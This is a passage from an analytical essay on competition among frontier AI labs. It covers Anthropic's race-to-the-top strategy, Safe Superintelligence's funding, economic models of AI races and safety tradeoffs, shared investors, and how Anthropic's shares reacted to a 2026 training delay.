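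His main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X after hearing this from a few candidates. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. For example, a business that receives a safety report from Anthropic might then ask every AI supplier for one.

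The theory gives a safety-focused lab a reason to grow, because rivals have little reason to copy a lab that rarely takes recruits or customers from them. Amodei says the leading company has the most influence, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works for a company that is not leading, but less powerfully.

### Safety as a selling point

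Amodei also wants to show that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". If customers pay more for a careful lab's models, safety work makes the existing business more valuable, and investors have less reason to object to that work.

Anthropic is well placed to test this because it sells mainly to businesses. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead largely to its early focus on them. A bank has more to lose from a model that leaks data or makes a costly mistake than someone using a chatbot for fun does. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* lists trust and cost among the things that matter to business customers.

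Anthropic presented itself to investors as a safety-focused company. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counted nine safety warnings among the risk factors, six of them about AI itself, including cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. But Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors bought shares in a company known for safety with little warning of what it might sacrifice.

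The prospectus's impressive sales figures don't show that customers are paying for safety. Huxiu reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending over $100,000 each, and net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. PitchBook had estimated retention at between 140% and 170% in June. Claude also became much more capable over that year, which could explain the increase in spending even if Anthropic's reputation played no part.

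Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers care a lot about capability. Revenue grew 45% in three months, which was slow for Anthropic. Mowshowitz links this to a period when people disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Usage-based charges made up 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so many customers could probably move their spending quickly when a rival's model was better.

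Reliability is also only part of safety. Businesses want a model that follows instructions, protects their data and rarely makes expensive mistakes. Some of the work this requires, such as training a model not to deceive its users, might help researchers keep control of more powerful systems. But a customer gains little when a lab spends three extra months checking a model that nobody can use yet. The commercial argument for caution is therefore weakest for delays, the kind of caution that most hurts a lab's chances in a winner-take-all race.

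### Raising money with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever tried to avoid the pressure to race by running Safe Superintelligence without customers. The company's founding statement promises "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It says that the company's investors support this plan and that its business model protects safety from short-term commercial pressure. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying this would keep the company out of a "competitive rat race".

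A company without sales also can't disappoint investors with a bad quarter. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* jokes that the company is safe until it has a product and revenue for investors to judge.

But a valuation that rests entirely on the AGI premise is more fragile. If investors halve their estimate of the company's chance of winning, its value halves, whereas the $1.5 trillion lab in the earlier example would lose only a third. Safe Superintelligence also said in its statement that it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and it never promised to go slowly.

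Safe Superintelligence has had no trouble raising money. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), it raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024 and another $2 billion at $32 billion in April 2025. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in June 2025. Safe Superintelligence refused, but its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. Nvidia invested about $5 billion in July 2026. It said it did so after getting "rare access" to the company's research, which suggests that a private look at the research can take the place of sales figures. Safe Superintelligence said its research was now "worth scaling" and that the money would increase its computing capacity tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

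Sutskever has softened the original plan. In a November 2025 interview quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, he said that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan", so the company would release even a superintelligence in stages. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August, without giving a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing him to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said a model would launch within days, but none did. By 14 November the company had released no model, product or paper in 29 months, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). If investors did press Sutskever, he has resisted them so far.

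The company has stayed far smaller than Anthropic, with about 50 employees and $8 billion raised. FutureSearch does not expect it to have a frontier-class model until around 2031. A company that publishes and sells nothing has few ways to influence its rivals, apart from competing for staff. Outsiders cannot check whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities. Even if it is, a less careful lab could build superintelligence first.

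### Whether the example is worth the extra speed

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which leads other labs to do both. He considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the world gets too little safety for the extra speed. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place.

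The claim about speed has some support. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), described OpenAI in July as racing intensely with Anthropic. It is harder to say how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic, since it would still have been competing with Google.

Some invented numbers show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and that Anthropic, by leading the field, makes every lab hurry and raises the chance to 24%. Its example has to cut that risk by more than a sixth to leave the world safer. If it cuts the risk by a third, the chance falls to 16%. If Anthropic were in second place, it might speed up the others less and raise the chance to only 22%. But it might also have less influence and cut the risk by only a quarter, to 16.5%, which is almost the same result as if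 it led. Small changes to these guesses would reverse the ranking, and nobody has measured either effect.

If others would build powerful AI nearly as fast without Anthropic, as Amodei believes, then Anthropic speeds up development only slightly and loses little safety by leading. But that belief also weakens the case for leading, because Anthropic then has to show that its lead changes how rivals behave.

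A lab can also be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. If every other lab's model had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's had a 10% chance, Anthropic could truthfully advertise its model as the safest while taking a risk that few people would accept. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents like the one at OpenAI, though less severe.

Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that good choices can make it very small. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts without argument that this approach will work for more powerful ones. They disagree largely about whether careful engineering and moderate caution are enough for superintelligence.

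Amodei himself now thinks that competing on safety is not enough without limits on the pace of AI progress. His September plan for pacing has three steps. Anthropic took the first on its own by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. The other two, limits on the pace of progress and international coordination, require other companies and governments to take part. Anthropic's November training delay went a little further than the first step. Still, the plan suggests that a race to the top works best for practices that do not cause a lab to fall behind in AI capabilities.

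### What would count as copying

The story about recruits is weak evidence by itself. Amodei does not say what X was or which companies became interested, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the approach but worries that candidates may mention X to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. They might adopt it, but could drop it once they realised their mistake.

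Better evidence would be a rival adopting a specific practice after Anthropic did, giving up some speed or revenue for it, and keeping it when it became inconvenient. The rival would also have to lack another obvious reason to change, such as a government request or an accident of its own. In July, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after a preview limited to trusted partners, but Hiscott and colleagues report that the US government had asked for the limit. It had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models, so government requests could explain both labs' caution without either copying the other.

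Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of one lab copying another. Anthropic committed to them in September, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These outside groups can publish their findings independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays. OpenAI therefore adopted a real practice that could embarrass it. But METR had already investigated OpenAI's own incident in August, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The practice clearly spread, but competition for staff or customers may have had little to do with it.

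OpenAI's leaders have also begun to talk more like Amodei. Sam Altman said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). These statements would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI held back a model because a safeguard was not ready.

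An earlier attempt to lead by example failed. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and quickly gained millions of users, and Anthropic began selling Claude a few months later. Letting evaluators in probably didn't slow OpenAI much, whereas copying Anthropic's restraint in 2022 would have meant giving up the most successful product launch in the industry's history.

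## What a delay costs when the prize goes to the first: race models and a worked example

When a lab delays a model, its chance of reaching AGI first falls slightly. Economists have modelled such races since the 1970s, and their models can provide a rough cost for a delay, given an estimate of the odds of winning.

### Pricing a six-week delay

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical firms working on the same invention, with the whole prize going to the first to succeed. Each firm succeeds at random, at a constant rate λ (lambda). A lab with a λ of 0.25 a year takes four years on average to succeed and has about a 22% chance of doing so in any one year.

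Suppose n such labs are racing and one of them stops for d years. It can still win only if all its rivals fail while it waits. One rival fails throughout that time with probability exp(−λd), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. All n − 1 rivals fail with probability exp(−(n − 1)λd). If they do, the lab rejoins the race on equal terms and wins with probability 1/n. Multiplying the two gives:

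chance of winning = exp(−(n − 1)λd) / n

With four labs, a λ of 0.25 and a six-week delay, the delayed lab's chance of being first falls from 25% to 22.9%, a relative fall of 8.3%. If the lab is worth $1.4 trillion and half of that value depends on being first, the delay costs its owners 8.3% of $700 billion, or about $58 billion.

The $1.4 trillion is within the range of Anthropic's market value since its listing, but the other inputs are invented. The next section covers how Anthropic's shares have moved. The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the value that depends on the race at $700 billion.

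| Assumption changed | Fall in the chance of winning | Cost to owners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | $58 billion |
| One rival instead of three | 2.8% | $20 billion |
| Each lab takes ten years on average | 3.4% | $24 billion |
| Each lab takes one year on average | 29% | $205 billion |
| The delay lasts six months | 31% | $219 billion |
| The winner gets half the prize and the other three split the rest | 8.3% | $19 billion |

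In the last row, the delay lowers the lab's chance of winning as much as before, but losing matters less. A quarter of the prize is $700 billion, so the whole prize is $2.8 trillion. A winner that takes half gets $1.4 trillion, and each loser gets $467 billion. The gap between winning and losing is now a third of the whole prize, so the winner-take-all premise accounts for two-thirds of the original $58 billion.

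The formula assumes that the lab makes no progress during the delay, but Anthropic postponed one training run and carried on with other research. If a lab kept half its usual rate of success for those six weeks, the cost would fall to about $29 billion.

A constant λ also means progress never accumulates, so a lab that has worked for five years is no closer to AGI than one that started today. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* and found that a firm with a tiny head start can sometimes drive its rivals out of the race, unless a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. If AGI research works like that, a six-week delay could remove much more than 8% of a lab's chance of winning when the race is close, and almost none of it when the lab is far ahead. Recursive self-improvement would make an early lead more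 valuable.

The example also holds each lab's effort constant, whereas Loury let firms choose how much to invest. Firms in his model pay for their research up front, and each invests less as the number of rivals grows, although the invention still arrives sooner. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde had firms pay for research only while the race lasted, and found that each firm works harder when it has more rivals. A lab has both kinds of costs, since it signs long contracts for computing capacity but can cut other spending at any time.

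### When winning could end in disaster

A delay may also make the lab's system safer. Suppose that if the lab wins, a disaster follows with probability q and makes the prize worthless to the lab's owners. Their expected payoff is then proportional to the lab's chance of winning multiplied by (1 − q).

If q is 10%, a lab that does not delay scores 0.25 × 0.90, or 0.225. A lab that delays six weeks for safety work has a 22.9% chance of winning, so it matches that score only if the work cuts q to 1.9%. The owners therefore gain only if the work removes more than four-fifths of the danger. If the disaster would also destroy the lab's existing $700 billion business, the work would still have to cut q to 3.7%.

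A 10% risk is not an outlandish assumption in this industry. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But his estimate covers AI in general, and q is the risk from one lab's winning system.

A much smaller reduction in q would justify the delay for the public. Suppose the disaster does $30 trillion of damage to everyone else, as in the earlier example, and that the rivals' systems are also 10% likely to cause one. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers q from 10% to 9.3% or lower, even if we count the owners' whole loss from the delay as a loss to society. That overstates society's loss, because other labs' owners gain most of what this lab's owners lose. If the damage were $300 trillion, a fall of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. The owners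 would still need q to fall to 1.9%, because they can lose no more than their stake.

Insurance normally helps with this problem because a company that must insure against the harm it might cause pays for that harm in advance, through its premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require frontier labs to carry catastrophe insurance. Insurers would then insist on minimum safety measures because, unlike labs, they do not have to choose between spending on safety and spending on capability.

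Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," to cover. Insurers could still enforce precautions against the harms they can afford to pay for, and many of those precautions might also prevent larger disasters. But they would have little financial reason to care how far the damage exceeded the policy limit.

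Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result by assuming that a disaster hits both players, whoever causes it. Suppose a lab expects its rival to deploy a system just as dangerous as its own. Deploying first gives the lab some chance of the prize, while waiting gives it almost none. The expected harm from a disaster is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the lab's choice. A larger disaster therefore does not discourage deployment, and the players may deploy even when each expects to lose by it. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region".

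The cancellation depends on the lab believing that waiting won't change the rival's plans or the danger of the rival's system. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide before the race starts whether to cooperate. They can both hold back if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

Tan suggests either making the player that causes the disaster liable for twice the cost each of the two players would bear, or sharing the prize with the loser. Liability on that scale might deter a government, but a company probably could not pay it, so sharing the prize may be more practical.

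### If every lab waits

An equal delay doesn't change any lab's chance of winning. If all four labs stop for the same six weeks, none can succeed during the pause, and each still has a 25% chance when they restart.

The owners still have to wait longer for the prize. At an interest rate of 10% a year, six weeks costs them about 1.1% of the $700 billion, or $8 billion, and the delay pays for itself if q falls from 10% to about 9%. A lab that delays alone also has to wait, and on the same terms it would need q to fall below 1%. The safety work is identical in the two cases, but a lab acting alone gives up part of its chance of winning to do it. (A later section covers laws that could impose such a delay.)

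*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds a more detailed model around the same result. In the model, three labs take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing capacity to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier than its rivals has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but if all three arrive a month earlier, nobody's odds change.

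Racing labs spend half their computing capacity on this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would extend the research to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would reduce their research from 50% of capacity to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. One lab acting alone therefore achieves about a quarter of the common rule's reduction in risk.

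These figures describe a scenario, and several of the inputs, including the 18 months and the 75%, come from forecasters' judgements. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%. Gan also set the value of a head start so that racing labs would choose to spend half their capacity on research, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much a head start is really worth. With that value, a lab that arrived six weeks late would lose about 7% of its chance of winning, which is close to the 8.3% from the patent-race formula, though both figures come from assumptions rather than measurements.

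In Gan's model, labs also earn nothing from customers while they race, and their joint payoff excludes losses to people outside the industry. Even so, the common rule would nearly stop their research. Gan finds that labs would slow to the same pace without a rule if each published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

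### Cutting safety to win

A lab can also race by taking less care, without changing its schedule. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this choice that predates both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. Its score is c − s, so more safety lowers the score, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's s and causes a disaster otherwise. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can overtake a more capable one by choosing less safety.

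A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

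s = μ / (e × n)

If that is more than 1, they take every precaution. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
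| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in all these cases except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is barely ahead has a strong reason to cut back on safety. Without that knowledge, a team chooses a level of safety that makes sense on average across the positions it might be in.

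A shareholder whose shares become worthless when another lab wins has an enmity, e, of 1, at least financially, even if they don't dislike the rival. A winner-take-all valuation therefore gives owners the highest enmity that Armstrong and colleagues consider. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly varies the loser's payoff in a model of two countries, and finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium.

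*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to modelling how investment affects a race. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and adding firms increases both speed and risk. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News that firms "may as well participate" because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they did.

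In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also adds danger depends on the number of firms. With few firms, the extra money can pay for safety as well as speed and make the outcome safer, while with many it makes the outcome more dangerous.

All these models assume that people calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 341 people played a simplified race and often chose the faster, unsafe option, even when the private risk of doing so could reach 90%. They were no more cautious in that version than in the one where the maximum was 60%. The players were members of the public with little at stake, so the result is better evidence of how competition affects people in general than of how a lab's board would behave.

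### Why a rival destroys the value of waiting

Suppose a lab has a new model that would be worth $4 billion if released today and $14 billion if released after another six months of testing. With no rival, the lab waits. Now suppose a rival has an equally good model, and whichever lab releases second will earn only $4 billion. If the rival plans to release after six months, the lab does better to release the day before. The rival can work this out and plan to release a day earlier still. The release date moves earlier until going first is worth no more than going second, which in this example is today. Both labs end up with $4 billion, and the extra $10 billion from waiting is lost.

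*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses this process, known as pre-emption. It shows that with two firms, the threat of being overtaken leaves the leader no better off than the follower, but that if going first brings only a small gain, both can wait for the later date that suits them best.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI models that might be unsafe in *AI Safety and Competition*. Two firms can each release now or test longer. When going first wins a larger share of the market, both may release early even though waiting would earn them more combined profit. In some cases a firm does so only because it expects the other to. But competition can also make firms too slow, because each may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from what goes wrong.

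Firms that can watch each other may be able to avoid pre-emption. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The firms care only about their own future profits, which a disaster would end for both. A disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they stay close to what safety research can handle, even without a law requiring it. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

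In Tan's model, a bigger disaster never slows anyone down, because each player expects the rival to go ahead regardless. It can stop the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can see when a rival slows down and respond to it.

Secrecy therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, and that is dangerous, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a large lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. When each firm is fairly sure that the other is reckless, both race until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps, but it can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm would rather the other stop first.

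In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, information increases the danger because teams choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to one another. Real labs can respond, so letting outside evaluators in is more likely to help than the model suggests, provided that rivals learn about a slowdown quickly and believe it.

### Investors with stakes in several labs

In these race models, each lab makes its own decisions and keeps its own winnings, as if it had a single owner, and none of the models treats investors as separate players. But many investors own shares in both leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. A WIRED analysis of PitchBook data, reported by NDTV, found about 90 such investors, or almost 42% of OpenAI's backers. By September the count was at least 95, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026).

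An investor like this loses less from a delay. In the four-lab example, the lab that waits six weeks lowers its chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points, and each of the others gains 0.7. Someone with 1% of the delaying lab loses about $580 million. If they also own 1% of one rival, they gain $190 million there, so their net loss is about $390 million. The delay is then worthwhile for them if it lowers q from 10% to 4.6%, whereas someone who owned only the delaying lab would need it to fall to 1.9%. An investor with 1% of all four labs loses nothing from the change in the odds, so any improvement in safety makes the delay worthwhile.

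Owning a rival's shares lowers an investor's enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues use the term, and equal stakes in every lab reduce it to zero. An investor who owned all the labs would want to maximise their joint profit, which is the benchmark Choi and colleagues use. This removes the reason to overtake a rival, but it does not make the investor pay for harm to the public, so even this owner could favour going faster than society would want.

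The shared investors probably have little power to slow the labs down. askhoma's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*, a repost of WIRED's article, quotes an analyst who says any single investor now owns such a small part of a lab that it has less influence over the company's direction. Founders and staff have much more influence, and they usually hold most of their wealth in one lab's shares.

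Diversified investors do not protect the lab's share price either. Someone who owns shares in all four labs may not care which one wins, but will still pay less for shares in the lab whose chance of winning has fallen. Raising money would then cost that lab more, even if all its shareholders were content with the delay.

Large shareholders could gain more influence, and competition authorities may not stop them. Tech Policy Press points out that merger law focuses on one company taking control of another, so it misses partial stakes spread across several labs.

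But some of the best-placed shareholders have another reason to prefer speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic and have signed large contracts to supply them with cloud computing or chips. If both labs slowed down together, these companies would lose little as shareholders but could lose sales as suppliers.

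## How investors have reacted to real delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose 15.86% that day. In the previous section's worked example, a delay of this length took about 4% off a lab's value. Too much else happened on the same day to tell from the rise what investors thought of the delay, so the rise is weaker evidence against that prediction than it looks.

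### What Anthropic announced

Dario Amodei published his essay before the market opened. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and protect its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. Nolan reported that the company could extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers can still use all current Claude models.

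Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher and closed at $106.45. The gain raised the company's market value by about $190 billion, to $1.42 trillion, according to a Korean report by 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*.

| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Close on the first day of trading | Just over $97 |
| Week of 23 November | Lowest price | $73.85 |
| 25 November | Close | About $83 |
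| 27 November | Close, after a 10.98% rise | About $92 |
| 30 November | Close, after the announcement | $106.45 |
| 3 December | Record high during trading | $123.18 |

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first close, and *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026) gives the low. *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the record. The closes for 25 and 27 November are calculated from the later percentage rises.

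### Testing the rise as an event study

Economists use event studies to estimate how a piece of news changed a share price. They compare the actual return with the return they would have expected without the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α (alpha) is its average return on days when the market does not move. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading data, often covering several months. They then measure the share's return over a chosen period, called the window. The abnormal return shows the effect of the news only if the news surprised investors and nothing else important happened in the window.

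Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate β, but a range of guesses for β gives similar abnormal returns. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45% on 30 November. Assuming α is zero, the abnormal return was 14.4% if Anthropic's shares normally move in line with the index, and 11.5% if they normally move three times as much.

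Some technology companies rose much more than the index that day, including the memory-chip maker Micron, up 6.7%, and Google's parent company Alphabet, up 7.4%. Comparing Anthropic with those companies would leave less of its rise unexplained. But Google owns part of Anthropic, so Alphabet's shares may have risen partly because Anthropic's did.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic's shares were already volatile. They fell as much as 13% on 24 November for no clear reason, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), then rose almost 11% on the last trading day before Amodei's essay. If a typical daily move is about 10%, a 14% rise is not very unusual, and a 4% fall caused by the delay would be indistinguishable from normal movement. To reliably detect a 4% effect, a researcher would need to average about 25 similar announcements, since (2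 × 10% ÷ 4%)² is 25.

The delay was also only partly a surprise. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on the day of the listing. That postponement may have been an earlier delay or the start of the same one. Anyone who bought shares at the offer price could have known that the company sometimes delayed training and had warned that safety measures might slow its capability gains compared with competitors. Investors newly learned that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, partly for alignment, and would reassign staff accordingly.

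### What else happened that day

Over the weekend, people in the industry passed on rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. On Monday, Reuters reported that the company planned an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considered this the most prominent of several reasons for the rise in Anthropic's stock.

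Gains in other companies' shares support that explanation. The security firms Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose 11.9% and 10.1%, and Zscaler and CrowdStrike rose more than 8%. New threats to encryption would give investors much more reason to buy all of these shares than a six-week delay at Anthropic would.

Investors were also hearing good news about sales. Seventeen minutes after the market opened, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) that the shares were up 8.85%. It pointed to rumours of strong November revenue and to analyst Jeff Pu's forecast that Anthropic's annualized revenue would grow about 10% in November, from $81 billion at the end of October. It did not mention the delay. If investors learn that a company's sales are 10% higher than they thought, and still pay the same multiple of revenue, its shares rise 10%. Sales news could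 therefore easily outweigh the predicted cost of a delay.

More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened, although Amodei's essay was already public. Investors usually react to simple news about a heavily traded company within minutes. They may have needed longer to digest an essay of more than 4,000 words, but the later gain fits better with news or rumours that spread during the day. Some buyers were probably also looking for a bargain after the previous week's fall.

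### Why investors might welcome a delay

Some of the rise could still have come from the delay. 정 reported a view in the market that the safety measures had increased trust in the company. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and it had faced public criticism over the previous month. Nolan reported that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, days after a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. For a company that depends on a reputation for caution, the benefit of restoring that reputation might outweigh the losses from a six-week delay.

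Investors may not usually reward this kind of caution. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay published in June, argues that they can reward a safety decision they can see, such as Anthropic's refusal to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude, but cannot put a price on restraint inside a training programme. Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract over that refusal, yet its valuation more than doubled between February and May. The refusal may have contributed little to that rise, because sales were growing so fast. In November, Amodei made a training decision visible by announcing it. If trust did raise the share price, a lab that delayed training without announcing it would not get the same benefit.

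Slowing down might also make business sense. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested in September that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A lab that already has good models can earn money from them for longer before spending money to replace them, and can use its computing capacity to serve customers instead of training a successor. Investors worried about the industry's spending might like that, even if they cared nothing about safety. But the benefit lasts only while customers are content with the existing models.

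A third possibility is that investors took the delay as a sign of strength. Waiting is less risky for a lab that is far ahead than for one that is barely ahead. Investors cannot see unreleased models, so they might have inferred from the delay that Anthropic had something its rivals lacked. The encryption rumours would have made that more believable. But Anthropic had not begun pretraining the delayed model, so nothing that model had done could have prompted the delay. At most, the delay was a sign of confidence in the models Anthropic already had.

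The price on one day can't show which of these explanations is right, but other evidence could. If the reason was trust, customers should spend more with Anthropic after the delay than they would have otherwise. If investors liked the savings, they should also welcome delays at labs with no reputation for safety. If they took the delay as a sign of strength, the shares should fall back if Anthropic's next models disappoint.

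### How large the delay was

The delay may also have been too small to matter, though Amodei called it substantial compared with the usual gap between the leading labs. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, for example, a six-week delay would equal almost half its lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a very different estimate. Lifland wrote that the group's model predicted a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is postponing one training run while its other research continues. It is also trying a 14-day wait before using each new model for research, which the group thinks would matter more if the company kept it up.

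Both could be right, because Amodei compares the delay with the gap between companies, while the AI Futures Project estimates when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic could release one model six weeks late and still reach a later, more dangerous level of capability only a few days behind schedule. Losing two to three days out of six weeks would leave it at about 94% of its usual pace. In the previous section's formula, that setback costs the owners $3 billion to $4 billion instead of $58 billion. This is at most 0.3% of the lab's value, which investors could reasonably ignore.

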